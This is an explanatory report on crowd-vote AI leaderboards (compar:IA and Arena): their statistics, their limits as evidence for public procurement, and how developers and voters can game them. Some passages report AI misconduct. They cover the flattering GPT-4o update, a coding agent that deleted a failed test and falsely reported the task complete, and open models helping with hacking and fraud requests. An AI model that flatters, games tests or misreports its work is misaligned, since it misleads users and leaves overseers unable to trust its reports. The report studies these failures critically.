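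The voting works like Arena's, and the first version of the site reused Arena's code. Visitors don't need an account, but they first tick a box agreeing that others may reuse the data. The site suggests some prompts, which visitors use for fewer than 6% of queries. Visitors can react to individual messages as well as vote on the whole conversation. When the site reveals the models' names, it also shows an estimate of the electricity each one used.

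The site also invites voters to judge the answers on criteria such as relevance and usefulness, according to compar:IA. This partly answers the objection that crowd votes come without reasons.

The team publishes the conversations along with the votes, so a developer whose model did badly can read the answers that lost. It leaves out about 5% of conversations, which software flagged as containing personal data, and lets researchers apply for access to the raw set.

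By 7 February 2026 the site had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, with about 89% of the data in French. The 250,000 appears to include reactions to single messages as well as votes on whole conversations. The public files that compar:IA lists on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, hold about 144,000 votes and 90,200 reactions, which add up to nearly that total. Outsiders can therefore check much more of the French ranking than of Arena's, which rests mostly on unpublished votes.

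The team built the ranking with PEReN, a government unit that gives French regulators technical help with digital platforms, and first published it in November 2025. The ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model, combines votes with reactions, and updates every week.

### A French model comes first

The French company Mistral led the first list with Mistral Medium 3.1, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash, according to aivancity, a French school that publishes its own AI rankings. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet was outside the top ten. The school called the ranking a "barometer of perception" and argued that voters reward fluent, friendly writing whether or not it is accurate. It also said that Mistral's French training data gave its models a clear advantage.

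Fixed benchmarks rank the models differently. Epoch AI's *Mistral Medium 3* puts the previous version of the winning model 25th of 115 at its release in May 2025, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Artificial Analysis, which runs fixed tests as well as votes, has a fixed test of reasoning in French. The top five models in its *Idioma Francês* all come from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of them are newer than the first French ranking, and only one point separates first place from fifth, so this isn't a direct contradiction. But it suggests that American models handle French well, and that the voters were rewarding something other than reasoning.

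Some of the criticism is weaker. The school wrote that Google's models were in the middle of the pack, although by its own account two of them ranked second and third. It said the ranking lacked a scientific methodology, but the method is standard and the data is public. It also recommended its own rankings as the most "unbiased" in the French-speaking market, which is a reason to discount its verdict on a rival. The advantage in French may not be a flaw, since a French tax office might reasonably want a model that writes good French.

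In the table of 16 June 2026 published in compar:IA's *From votes to a leaderboard* (2026), two Mistral models ranked second and third, with rank intervals that overlapped their neighbours', but three older ones ranked 104th, 107th and 108th out of 112. Loyalty to a French company can't easily explain that spread, especially as voters don't see the models' names until after they vote.

The team mostly agrees with its critics. Its announcement of the ranking didn't claim to identify the best model and acknowledged that style might sway voters more than accuracy, according to Plushcap's *Classement compar:IA*, a summary of the post. The team presented the ranking as a complement to technical evaluations, and the school also ended by recommending that evaluators combine public votes with technical tests. The two sides disagree about how much the ranking is worth, but both take something like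 the middle position.

### What the government says its ranking is for

Above the table, the government states that the ranking "is not intended to be an official recommendation". It adds that the ranking reflects users' subjective preferences and doesn't evaluate technical performance or whether the answers are true. Termignon and colleagues call its main role "exploratory and educational, not a formal benchmark".

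In a press release before an AI summit, DINUM had described the service less carefully, as a platform for evaluating French-language models. The later disclaimer should carry more weight because it is much more specific, while the press release gave only a short description in a list of projects.

The state's disclaimer also makes decisive use of the ranking very awkward. If the tax office took points off a bid because of its model's place on compar:IA, the bidder could quote the state's statement that the ranking measures neither accuracy nor technical performance. Using the ranking for screening is easier to reconcile with the disclaimer, as long as nobody treats a place on the list as approval. A strict cutoff would still be hard to justify, because models on either side of it can have nearly equal scores. In the June table, an OpenAI model was 30th with 1,069 points and a DeepSeek model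 was 31st with 1,068.

A buyer can also use the table more loosely, to find candidates it might have overlooked. The small model in 11th place had 1,114 points, 23 fewer than the Mistral model in third, but the site estimates that it used 84 milliwatt-hours of electricity per 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models produce), compared with 4,134 for the Mistral model. An office that pays for its computing might try the small model first, though it would still need to check whether the model answers tax questions correctly.

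### EvalAP and the buyer's own tests

The state has a separate tool for testing of that kind. *EvalAP*, by Etalab, the state's open-data department, describes software built for the department to evaluate language models. Users of the software work with datasets, models, metrics and experiments. In the tax office's case, the dataset could be a few hundred past letters with approved replies, and the metric could be the share of answers that state the law correctly. An experiment would run each candidate model on the same letters. The software is free for anyone to reuse, according to data.code.gouv.fr's *etalab-ia / evalap*, an entry in the government's catalogue of code.

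It makes sense to use compar:IA to collect public preferences and EvalAP to test whether models meet an administration's needs. compar:IA can't easily be used for such tests because its prompts may be published, so an official who followed the rules would not paste in a real taxpayer's letter. Termignon and colleagues write that the possibility of publication makes people reluctant to enter confidential work, and that law, healthcare and internal administration are sparsely covered.

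To narrow the gap, the team is considering specialised versions of the site for fields such as public administration, with a controlled group of voters and restricted access to the data. Tax inspectors could then vote on answers to real tax questions. This would be closer to a buyer's trial than to a crowd ranking, and it would be less open than the present site and therefore harder to check.

### Has any ministry bought a model because of its rank?

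No French ministry appears to have cited compar:IA in a purchase. Stéphanie Schaer, DINUM's director, explained the state's criteria to a parliamentary inquiry in April 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 25*, 2026). A circular from the prime minister that February tells administrations to choose digital tools based on performance in the job, digital sovereignty (control over dependence on non-European suppliers) and security. At best, crowd votes provide some evidence about only the first of these.

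*Le déploiement de l'intelligence artificielle dans les administrations publiques* (Letier, Mercier and colleagues, 2026) is a review of the state's use of AI by three government inspectorates. The inspectorates want contracts to require documentation and the ability to audit a system and switch supplier. Their summary and thirteen proposals don't mention crowd rankings, but they do recommend involving users in judging what an AI tool has achieved. They report that AI tools helped staff at one public feedback service cut the average response time from 19 days to 3, while satisfaction rose among the people who use the service.

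The state does buy from Mistral. An agreement from the Ministère de l'Économie (2025) committed DINUM to supplying an assistant based on Mistral's commercial Medium model in the last quarter of 2025, the same quarter in which Mistral Medium 3.1 topped the first ranking. A simpler explanation than the ranking is that the government chose Mistral for sovereignty. The Assemblée nationale (2026) found that people who used Mistral's chatbot, the second most used after ChatGPT, also chose it mostly for sovereignty rather than performance.

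The state also tested an assistant on its own staff. DINUM gave out 10,000 licences between December 2025 and June 2026, and DITP, the government's reform directorate, studied how officials used the tool, what they thought of it and what effect it had, according to its *Expérimentation de l'Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026). This study is far more relevant than a crowd ranking to a decision about extending the assistant to more officials.

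### Denmark first

The French team is offering its software to other countries, starting with Denmark, Sweden and Lithuania. The Digital Public Goods Alliance (2025) added compar:IA in November 2025 to its register of open technology that serves the public. The Danish digitisation agency supports Denmark's version, ai-arenaen.dk, which offers 35 models, according to DataEthics.eu's *Are you all for European Values, Chose a European AI Service*.

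A country with access to a voting site still has to wait for a useful ranking. By February 2026, compar:IA had collected only 1,240 prompts in Danish, while the team's target for each new language is tens of thousands of prompts and votes. A small country can get evidence faster by having specialists write its own tests, which don't require a crowd of voters. In Norway, the research centre Simula ran Norwegian-specific tests on 21 language models, which it published in August 2026 with *State of AI in Norway* (2026).

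### Does public ownership remove the conflict of interest?

Public ownership removes the conflict of interest that worries Arena's critics. The Ministry of Culture and DINUM fund compar:IA, which sells nothing to developers and earns no more when they test more models. Google and Microsoft, whose models are on the list, initially gave the project free computing, so it was not fully separate from developers. It now pays for its own computing.

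But a government can also favour a particular company. The French government said in *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025) that it would use public purchasing to support the French AI industry, and cited Mistral as an example of doing more with less. Schaer told the inquiry that the state's shared AI systems rely on a "solid" partnership with Mistral. DINUM therefore helps run a ranking in which one of its suppliers competes, and it answers to a government that wants that supplier to succeed.

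Mistral also has personal links to the French state. Cédric O, a former digital minister, became a co-founder and shareholder in April 2023, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026). He had left the government in May 2022, and his role as an adviser to the company ended eight months before compar:IA opened, so this is not evidence about the ranking itself. A foreign bidder might still notice how close the company and the state have been.

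There appears to be no evidence that anyone has tilted the French ranking, and because the data is public, changing votes or scores would be risky. Choices made before anyone votes are a harder problem, because each can move a model up or down and publishing the votes doesn't undo that. The team picks the models, and says it goes by popularity, diversity and relevance, with particular attention to open models. It also controls the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. Termignon and colleagues report that open models originally ran without one while commercial models usually came with their own, which may have put the open models at a disadvantage. They also suspect that the way they present the site encourages questions about French language and culture.

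The French conflict of interest is in some ways easier to police than Arena's, because everyone knows the French state would like Mistral to win. Outsiders could compare Mistral's results with French-language votes on another site, or rerun a sample of prompts with different system prompts. With Arena, they would first have to guess which customer Arena might want to please.

The conflict would get much worse if the state's own ranking could decide who wins a contract, because the same government would be promoting a company, ranking it against its rivals and awarding contracts partly on the result. An American bidder who lost to Mistral would have good reason to complain even if every vote were honest, and might have nowhere to take the complaint. The team provides a form for reporting personal data that its software has missed, but its paper describes no procedure for a developer to contest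 a rank.

One remedy is to separate the body that ranks models from the one that buys them, much as many countries keep their statistics office at a distance from ministers. PEReN's involvement doesn't achieve this, because PEReN is also part of the state. Shared European control might do more, since a Danish or Swedish official has little reason to care whether a French company comes first. But the participating countries haven't yet settled how to govern the service together, and European governments might still prefer a European winner, which for now would often mean Mistral.

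## What a preference vote measures

A tax office wants its letters to be correct, but an Arena voter records only which of two answers they liked better. People dislike answers they can see are wrong, so votes must contain some information about correctness. Two large 2026 analyses of Arena's data give an idea of how much.

### What wins a vote

In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) studied 115,396 votes on English-language prompts from the summers of 2024 and 2025. The AI model GLM 5.2 scored each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10, and other software measured length, formatting and tone. The researchers estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning when everything else about the two answers was the same. The table shows their results for a voter with average tastes and excludes votes that rejected both answers.

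| Advantage of one answer over an otherwise identical one | How often it wins |
|---|---|
| Accuracy score of 7 instead of 3 | 73% |
| Accuracy score of 10 instead of 7 | 57% |
| Longer by one standard deviation | 60% |
| Contains a table | 54% |

(One standard deviation is a lot of extra text. Judging by the spread of lengths in the data, it means roughly three times as many words.)

Accuracy had the largest effect of anything the researchers measured, which supports the case made by Arena's defenders. But most of that effect comes from voters rejecting bad answers. They only slightly prefer a perfect answer to one that scores 7 out of 10, though in a letter about tax the difference could be a wrong deadline. Extra length can cancel that preference. Based on the estimated effects of accuracy and length, a longer answer that scores 7 should beat a shorter, perfect one about 52% of the time.

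The longer answer has an advantage of about 68 points on Arena's scale, more than twice the gap between first and tenth place in the table of 18 November. Some of that advantage may be deserved, since a longer answer often covers more of what the person wanted to know. But people who can't check the facts may also choose the longer answer because it looks more thorough.

Tone mattered less. A positive tone made almost no difference on average, and tentative wording made an answer slightly less likely to win than an equally accurate one without it. Even this small effect is unwelcome for a tax office, which needs to say in its letters when the law is unclear.

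The accuracy scores are uncertain because an AI model assigned them. When Fradkin and colleagues had a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, score a sample of the answers, the two models put an estimated 81% in the same band (low, middle or high). Errors in the scores would tend to make accuracy look less important to voters than it is.

Some votes can't have much to do with accuracy. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) found over 1,000 prompts in Arena's 2025 data that were just greetings, such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner 79% of the time for these prompts, compared with about 73% across all prompts. The researchers considered these choices arbitrary, but a model gains points if voters consistently prefer its greetings.

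### Style control

Arena has tried to separate style from substance. In August 2024 its team introduced style control, which adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(a − b + s)/400))

The new term, s, is the number of points A's answer gains or loses through its style in that comparison. The 2024 version used four features: length, headings, lists and bold text. For each one, it divided the difference between the two answers by their total, so an 800-word answer against a 400-word one gave a value of one third. Each feature also had a weight, which was estimated together with the models' scores.

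The calculation can separate a model's strength from the effect of its style because the model's answers vary in length and formatting. If A wins more often when its answers are long than when they are brief, the calculation attributes the difference to length. The published score is the strength term, a, alone, which predicts how A would do if both answers had the same length and formatting.

Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, which would normally put A 70 points ahead. If A tends to write longer answers and the extra length is worth 40 points, A's adjusted lead is 30 points. A should then beat B about 54% of the time when their answers are the same length.

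Length had by far the largest weight. After the adjustment, two small models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and xAI's Grok-2 mini, dropped below most of the leading models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose, and on the list for hard prompts Claude tied for first and Llama came third. Arena made style control the default in 2025, so its main ranking includes the adjustment.

Style control may remove too much of the credit for length, because a good answer to a three-part tax question needs to be longer than a careless one. It also can't detect mistakes, so if two answers have the same length and layout and one gets the law wrong, the adjustment won't favor the correct one.

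### Checking two million claims

In July 2026 Arena began to check answers directly for factual mistakes. It drew about 170,000 comparisons at random from its text and web-search rankings and used software to split the answers into separate claims. AI agents then searched the web and estimated the probability that each claim was true. The answer with the higher average probability won the comparison on facts, regardless of which answer the voter had chosen.

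Across more than 2 million claims, models that did well with voters were only slightly more likely to do well on facts. Arena called the two signals "largely orthogonal", meaning mostly unrelated. When it gave facts more weight, OpenAI's GPT models rose or held steady, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or held steady. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply.

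About 87% of the claims in the text ranking's answers were true, and answers contained five claims on average. If errors occurred at random, about half of five-claim answers would have none (0.87^5 ≈ 0.50). Errors probably cluster in bad answers, so the real share of error-free answers is likely higher. Among professional fields, answers about law and government were the least accurate, though the differences between fields were small.

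Accuracy has the largest effect on single votes but little effect on the ranking. Fradkin and colleagues' data suggest this is because differences between models explain only 9% of the variation in accuracy scores, while the rest is variation among answers from the same model. Voters often pick an accurate answer over an inaccurate one, but over thousands of votes every model produces plenty of both. A model's regular habits, such as writing at length, don't average out in this way.

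The two analyses also measured different things. GLM 5.2 graded each answer as a whole, while Arena checked only claims that someone could verify on the web. An answer can contain five true statements about tax and still fail to address the taxpayer's question.

Arena now offers a version of the ranking that fits one set of scores to both votes and fact checks, with a 25% weight on the fact checks. An answer with no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are true and beats one whose claims are false, so a model loses nothing on facts by declining to guess. Visitors have to switch this version on and can't change the weight, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*. Arena defends the modest weight by pointing out that the checking is "very pedantic" and that a model can avoid every error by saying nothing useful, but a buyer such as a tax office might still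 want facts to count for more.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

A company that relies on its users' approval can end up with a model that flatters them, as OpenAI found in April 2025. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that the model praised poor ideas and agreed with almost anything they said. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

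In the account it published that May, OpenAI said that its usual automated tests had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users' reaction over the testers', and later called this the wrong decision. It also thought that a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks was part of the cause, because it had weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

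Someone who shows a chatbot their business plan and is told it is brilliant enjoys the praise and clicks thumbs-up. They may not find out for months that the plan was bad.

The parallel with Arena is imperfect. ChatGPT's users rated one answer at a time, while an Arena voter compares two, and flattery may look sillier next to a sober reply. Users also helped expose ChatGPT's flattery by complaining within days, but they had seen it repeatedly, and an Arena voter may see a model only once. Developers can also seek approval deliberately, as Meta did with a Llama 4 entry that Arena described as customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025).

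### Failures that voters can't see

Rare failures would barely affect a model's score even if every voter were careful and had no taste for flattery. Suppose a model invents a tax deadline once in every thousand answers. The leader in the November table had 4,273 votes, so about four voters would have seen such an answer. If all four noticed and voted against it, the model's score would drop by less than half a point, compared with a margin of error of 10 points. An office that used this model to write a million letters a year would give about a thousand people a false deadline.

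Other failures are fairly common but don't show on the screen. A voter can run a program and see that its login page works, but not that the page lets an attacker read the customer database. Agents can also hide their own failures. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents overstating their success in about 2%. In one, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and reported the conversion as complete, so a user who read only the report would have been satisfied.

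A model's answer doesn't show how the supplier handles data. The same model can write the same letter whether the company running it deletes the taxpayer's details that night or keeps them for years, so the tax office couldn't learn which it does from any number of votes.

Votes also can't show what a model would tell someone with bad intentions. Frontier models now have knowledge that could help a malicious person cause mass harm, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026. Few Arena voters ask about such things, and most who do wouldn't know whether any instructions they received would work.

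A model that refuses a dangerous request may lose the vote, because the person who asked wanted an answer and the other model may have given one. Arena notes that uninformative refusals do badly with voters. The same can happen with ordinary requests. If someone asks a tax office's chatbot what their neighbour earns, the chatbot should refuse, but the person will probably dislike the refusal. A developer who trained a model only to win votes would therefore have a reason to make it refuse less.

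### Arena's rankings for experts and agents

Besides its main text ranking, Arena publishes many others, including one for hard prompts and one for expert-level prompts, Arena Expert, which it recommends for telling the strongest models apart. People who ask expert questions probably know more about the answers than the average visitor, so correctness should affect these rankings more than the main one. But the rankings still rely on votes, and even an experienced programmer can overlook a security hole, especially when voting on a free website.

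Arena's agent rankings depart further from voting. Arena assigns a model to each session at random, records the outcome, and compares the model's average result with that of an even mix of all the models. If agents succeed at 62% of tasks overall and one model succeeds at 70%, Arena credits that model with 8 percentage points. Since users don't choose the model, a model can't score well merely because people with easier tasks pick it.

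But much of what Arena records in these sessions is still approval. The first version of the ranking, from June 2026, averaged five signals. Three came from users: whether they marked the task a success, whether they praised the agent more than they complained, and whether they accepted its corrections. The other two came from the computer's records: how quickly the agent recovered from a failed command and whether it tried to use a tool that doesn't exist.

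The size of a model's lead can depend on the mix of signals in the ranking. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), based on about a million sessions, Claude Fable 5.2 led by 107 points in November. On task completion alone, it came second, 8 points behind Claude Sonnet 5.5. Its large lead must therefore come from the other three signals. Two of these, praise and response to corrections, depend on how users react.

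The Alignment Index of October 2026 is the strongest part of Arena's reply. It covers 27 models and 90,000 sessions of real work. According to IT之家, it checks whether agents take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements or facts to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished a task. Arena lists it with the agent rankings, so it presumably uses the same method, comparing each model's failure rate with the average across models.

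An agent that deletes a file without permission has failed, even if the user is delighted with the result. If the index counts this as a failure, it isn't a preference measure. The index also counts failures that a voter would miss, such as an agent claiming to have run a check when it didn't.

A judge still has to decide what counts as permission, and with 90,000 sessions that judge is almost certainly an AI model. Arena's own research found that AI judges favour their own answers, so a buyer should ask which model did the judging. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the first list, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. The index also has too few sessions to measure very rare failures well. It averages about 3,300 sessions per model, so a failure that happens once in a thousand sessions would appear about three times.

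Arena no longer uses votes to assess how models handle dangerous requests. On 3 December 2026 it published a test of 15 models whose weights anyone can download, according to *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Arena picked 735 requests that a model should refuse, involving hacking, fraud and invasion of privacy, from 180,000 real conversations. Each model attempted each request five times in a sealed environment, and other AI models judged whether it had helped.

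On average, the models helped in about 15% of attempts. The rate ranged from 3.6% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. When Arena counted every request that a model helped with at least once in five tries, the average rose to 28.8%. A voter who saw one refusal could easily have thought the model was safe. The test hasn't yet covered GPT, Claude or Gemini, which a tax office might well be considering.

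### Which official questions a vote can answer

The tax office can use a vote to learn which of two letters people find clearer or more polite. The answers depend mostly on readers' opinions, so a vote is better evidence than an expert's guess, as long as the voters resemble the people who will get the letters.

On correctness, votes are most useful as a warning. If a model loses three-quarters of its comparisons on tax questions, its answers probably have a fault that ordinary readers can see, and the office should look at the answers that lost. A narrow win is much weaker evidence, because slightly longer answers could have produced it. To find out which model applies the law correctly, the office needs someone who knows the law to mark the letters.

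The office can't learn from votes how often a model will invent a deadline, whether its code is secure or where taxpayers' details will end up. Nor can a licensing authority learn from them whether a model would help someone make a weapon. Most voters see answers such as poems and travel plans, and a model that would help make a weapon can write these as well as one that would refuse.

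## How developers and voters can change the ranks

Votes are useful to the tax office only if they are honest and the ranked model is the one on sale. Developers can influence a ranking through the models they enter, and voters can distort it by voting dishonestly or carelessly. The evidence about voters comes almost entirely from simulations, while the evidence about developers also includes a record of what they did on the live site.

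### Private testing

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names. Visitors see these models in ordinary comparisons, but Arena publishes scores only for models that are publicly available. A developer can therefore test several versions, release the one that scored best, and never reveal the other scores.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues investigated how common this was. They studied about 2 million comparisons, including 5,800 they collected from the live site between January and March 2025. In those three months they identified 27 private versions from Meta, all shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 in the ranking for models that read images. The researchers found no private versions from universities.

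Several of the study's authors, including the first, work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They disclose this and say they began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer comparisons than its rivals.

Arena replied that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for. It said it had helped Cohere test nine versions in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. The researchers say Cohere had never tested privately before their study. Arena also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several versions, which suggests that its published rules hadn't made this clear, so small developers may not have known they could.

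### Why the best of ten scores too high

Suppose a model's true score is 1,400 and luck typically moves a test result about 5 points up or down. (A published margin of ±10 implies about this much luck, because a 95% margin is roughly twice the typical error.) If the developer tests the model once, it can expect a score of 1,400. If it instead enters ten identical copies under different code names and publishes only the best result, that result will average about 1,408 because some copies will be lucky, even though the model is no better. The best of 27 copies will average about 1,410, and the best of 50 about 1,411.

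This kind of luck fades as new votes come in. If the lucky copy had 4,000 votes in testing and gets another 4,000 after its release, its expected advantage falls from 8 points to 4. If Arena stopped counting the test votes on release, the advantage would disappear at once.

The gain lasts longer when the versions really differ. Suppose the true scores of ten versions are typically 15 points above or below 1,400. The version that wins the test will then have a true score of about 1,422 on average, and new votes won't erase that gain. Arena regards this as a benefit, because a good benchmark should help people find the best model. But the test finds the version that voters like most, and a less popular version that made fewer mistakes might have served the tax office better.

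Singh and colleagues submitted pairs of Cohere's Aya Vision models, which answer questions about images, to the live site. Two identical copies of the smaller model scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them.

Arena objected that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is correct, since with margins of about 20 points on each score, chance alone would produce a gap of 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But a developer who can discard the lower score still benefits from the noise, so the objection doesn't answer the criticism.

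The two sides disagreed most about the size of the effect. The paper's summary says that testing ten versions in its simulation gains about 100 points, while the main text gives about 50 points for twenty versions. These figures can't both be right, since testing more versions can't lower the expected best score. Arena pointed out that the result depends on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers had chosen. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as more votes arrive.

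Arena's figure is plausible if luck is the only cause, and it is close to the result of the example above. But 11 points can matter in a tender. Only 29 points separated first place from tenth in November 2026, so 11 points would move a model about three places near the top and many more in the middle, where scores are closer together. Voters would hardly notice the difference, since a model with an 11-point lead over another should win about 51.6% of their comparisons.

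### The Llama 4 episode

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on Arena. Users were confused because the model they tried seemed worse than models ranked below it. A likely reason is that Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality", according to the news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

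In a statement Willison quotes, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customised model. It said Meta's interpretation of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons for public review, promised to add the version that anyone could download, and said it would update its rules.

A tax office that chose Maverick because of its rank would have received a different model from the one voters had liked, even if every vote was genuine.

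In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena said it would label a model's score "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, and would keep the label until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes. The label Arena introduced in September 2025, "preliminary", covers more models. It applies to any model that Arena tested anonymously and the developer then released, until "enough" fresh votes have come in. Buyers who award points for rank in a tender would have to specify how they treat preliminary scores, or a supplier could benefit by releasing a model just before the deadline.

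Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by permanently publishing every tested version's score and limiting each developer to a small number of private versions at a time, such as three. Arena promised neither in its reply. The researchers didn't withdraw their criticism, and they presented all four main findings again at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference.

A buyer still needs to check which version a rank belongs to. Arena's rankings include previews, and some models appear at several settings, such as "high" and "max". In June 2026, Arena removed the preview of Qwen3.7 Plus from one ranking on the day it added the released model. A supplier could quote one version's rank and deliver another version without saying anything false about the ranking.

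### More data for the largest developers

Developers can also learn from comparisons, because their models receive real prompts from users. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of this data and OpenAI 20.4%. A single model from one of these companies took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest figure for Reka, a small developer, was 3.3%. Developers who host their own models can keep all the prompts those models receive, but those who rely on another company to host a model can ask Arena for only 20% of the data involving it.

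Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the largest companies often make several of them. It also rejected a claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the total, and gave a figure of 40.9%. The two sides mostly counted different things. The paper puts fully open-source models at 8.9% and models whose developers release only the weights at 29.7%, for a combined 38.6%, which is close to Arena's number.

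To test whether Arena data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples. On a set of difficult Arena prompts, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so training on Arena data made the model better at Arena's kind of prompt without improving its general knowledge.

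Arena's objection to the fixed questions and the AI judge is fair, but Arena later succeeded in training an image model on votes, which supports the same conclusion. Old prompts are useful partly because some are sent again. In a sample of prompts sent to Cohere's models, 7.3% of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

Arena also decides when to stop showing a model. By spring 2025 it had stopped or nearly stopped showing 80% of proprietary models and 88% to 89% of open ones. Retiring a model can distort the ranking because its score then depends on older prompts. The researchers simulated four models while the prompts shifted from one kind of task to another, and retiring one model halfway through changed the order of all four. Arena agreed to mark retired models clearly.

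### Entering copies openly

A developer can benefit from luck without private testing. It can enter several copies or near-copies of a model, called clones, under different names, leave them all in the public ranking, and advertise whichever does best.

Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, proved that this can work even if voters behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. They compare a clone to an extra lottery ticket, because it receives its own votes and has its own chance of a lucky score. Adding a clone also gives every other model a new opponent, which can raise or lower the original's score. But with enough models and votes, the extra chance outweighs this effect for any model that could plausibly come first.

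If ten developers each enter one model and all the models are equally good, each developer has a 10% chance of first place. If one developer enters five copies of its model instead of one, the ranking has fourteen models, and that developer's chance rises to 5 in 14, or about 36%.

To see how much clones could matter on Arena, the researchers simulated new votes, treating its published scores from 1 January 2026 as the true ones. Some models gained seven or more places from a single clone. Gains were larger in rankings with few votes per pair of models, such as those for coding and expert prompts. They were also larger for models whose scores were close to those of many others, because a few lucky points were enough to pass several of them.

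Hays and colleagues propose a remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each developer ranks its own models in advance, and no model can then score higher than one its developer placed above it. Suppose a developer enters clones X and Y and ranks X first. If X scores 1,410 and Y scores 1,425, the site lowers Y to 1,410. If X scores higher, both scores stand. Either way, the developer's best score is X's, so entering Y gains the developer almost nothing. The site can apply this rule without identifying which models are clones.

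The remedy depends on developers knowing their own models and ranking them honestly. For instance, a developer might put a weaker open model first to protect its chances in a separate list of open models. If a developer gets the order wrong, the rule could keep a good model's rank too low no matter how many votes it receives. The researchers therefore suggest a version that applies the rule only when two models' confidence intervals overlap. Arena's changelog, which runs to October 2026, doesn't mention adopting the remedy.

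### Voters who recognise the models

Anyone who wants to vote for a particular model has to recognise it from its answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) shows that simple software can do this by learning how models typically word their answers. With well-chosen prompts, the software identified most of the models tested with more than 95% accuracy. Two of Arena's founders, Angelopoulos and Chiang, co-wrote the paper.

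The team then simulated rigged votes in an offline copy of the ranking. The table shows what three of the moves would have taken.

| Move | Rigged votes | Prompts sent |
|---|---|---|
| From 2nd place to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| From 5th place to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| From 129th place to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker has to send far more prompts than it casts votes, because most comparisons don't include the model it wants to help. The extra prompts give the site a chance to notice the attack. With no defences, an attack would have cost about $440, nearly all of it for preparing the software. If the site ignored repeated prompts, the attacker would need new ones at about $2.20 each, and moving from fifth place to first would cost roughly $450,000. That is a lot for a small developer but could be worth paying to win a large government contract.

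Arena already limited how often people could vote, blocked bots and looked for suspicious users, and was adding logins and further bot checks. The researchers also tested a way to detect people whose votes differ from the usual pattern. It caught careless attackers, but not those who voted according to the published ranking whenever their own model was absent. The site could catch these attackers too by publishing slightly altered scores, because their votes would match the errors. But a tax office could hardly reject a bid because of a score that the site had deliberately altered.

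An attacker can also use comparisons that don't include its model, since those votes affect its score too. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested this on about 1.7 million past votes in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. They report that hundreds of new votes can raise a model's rank. In their main test, which used 20,000 new votes (about 1.2% of the total), voting only in comparisons that included the target model raised it by about four places on average, while voting in every comparison raised it by about ten.

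That test assumed the attacker could always identify both models. In a more realistic test, with 25 models and software that sometimes misidentified them, an attacker with access to all past votes raised a model five places on average, and one who knew only the published scores raised it three. So publishing the votes helps attackers as well as auditors, but keeping them secret doesn't stop an attack.

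The defences that Min and colleagues tried were only partly effective. Suspending users who repeated the same vote many times removed 80% of the gain from one crude method, but attackers could avoid this by varying their votes. Another defence discarded any win by a model that had less than a 30% chance of winning according to the existing scores, but rigging still raised models by six or seven places. This filter would also discard honest votes for unexpected winners, making it harder for an underrated model to rise.

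### Careless votes

Some voters click without reading. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced 10% of 55,000 Arena votes on 64 models with random choices. Of the three models they followed, one rose five places, one fell five, and one did not move.

Random votes can easily help one model and hurt another in this dataset because the models had fewer than 2,000 votes each on average, even though such votes don't favour any model in the long run. The effect should be much smaller for a model with 150,000 votes. When the researchers instead used 10% of the votes to promote a chosen model, each of the three models rose by at least four places.

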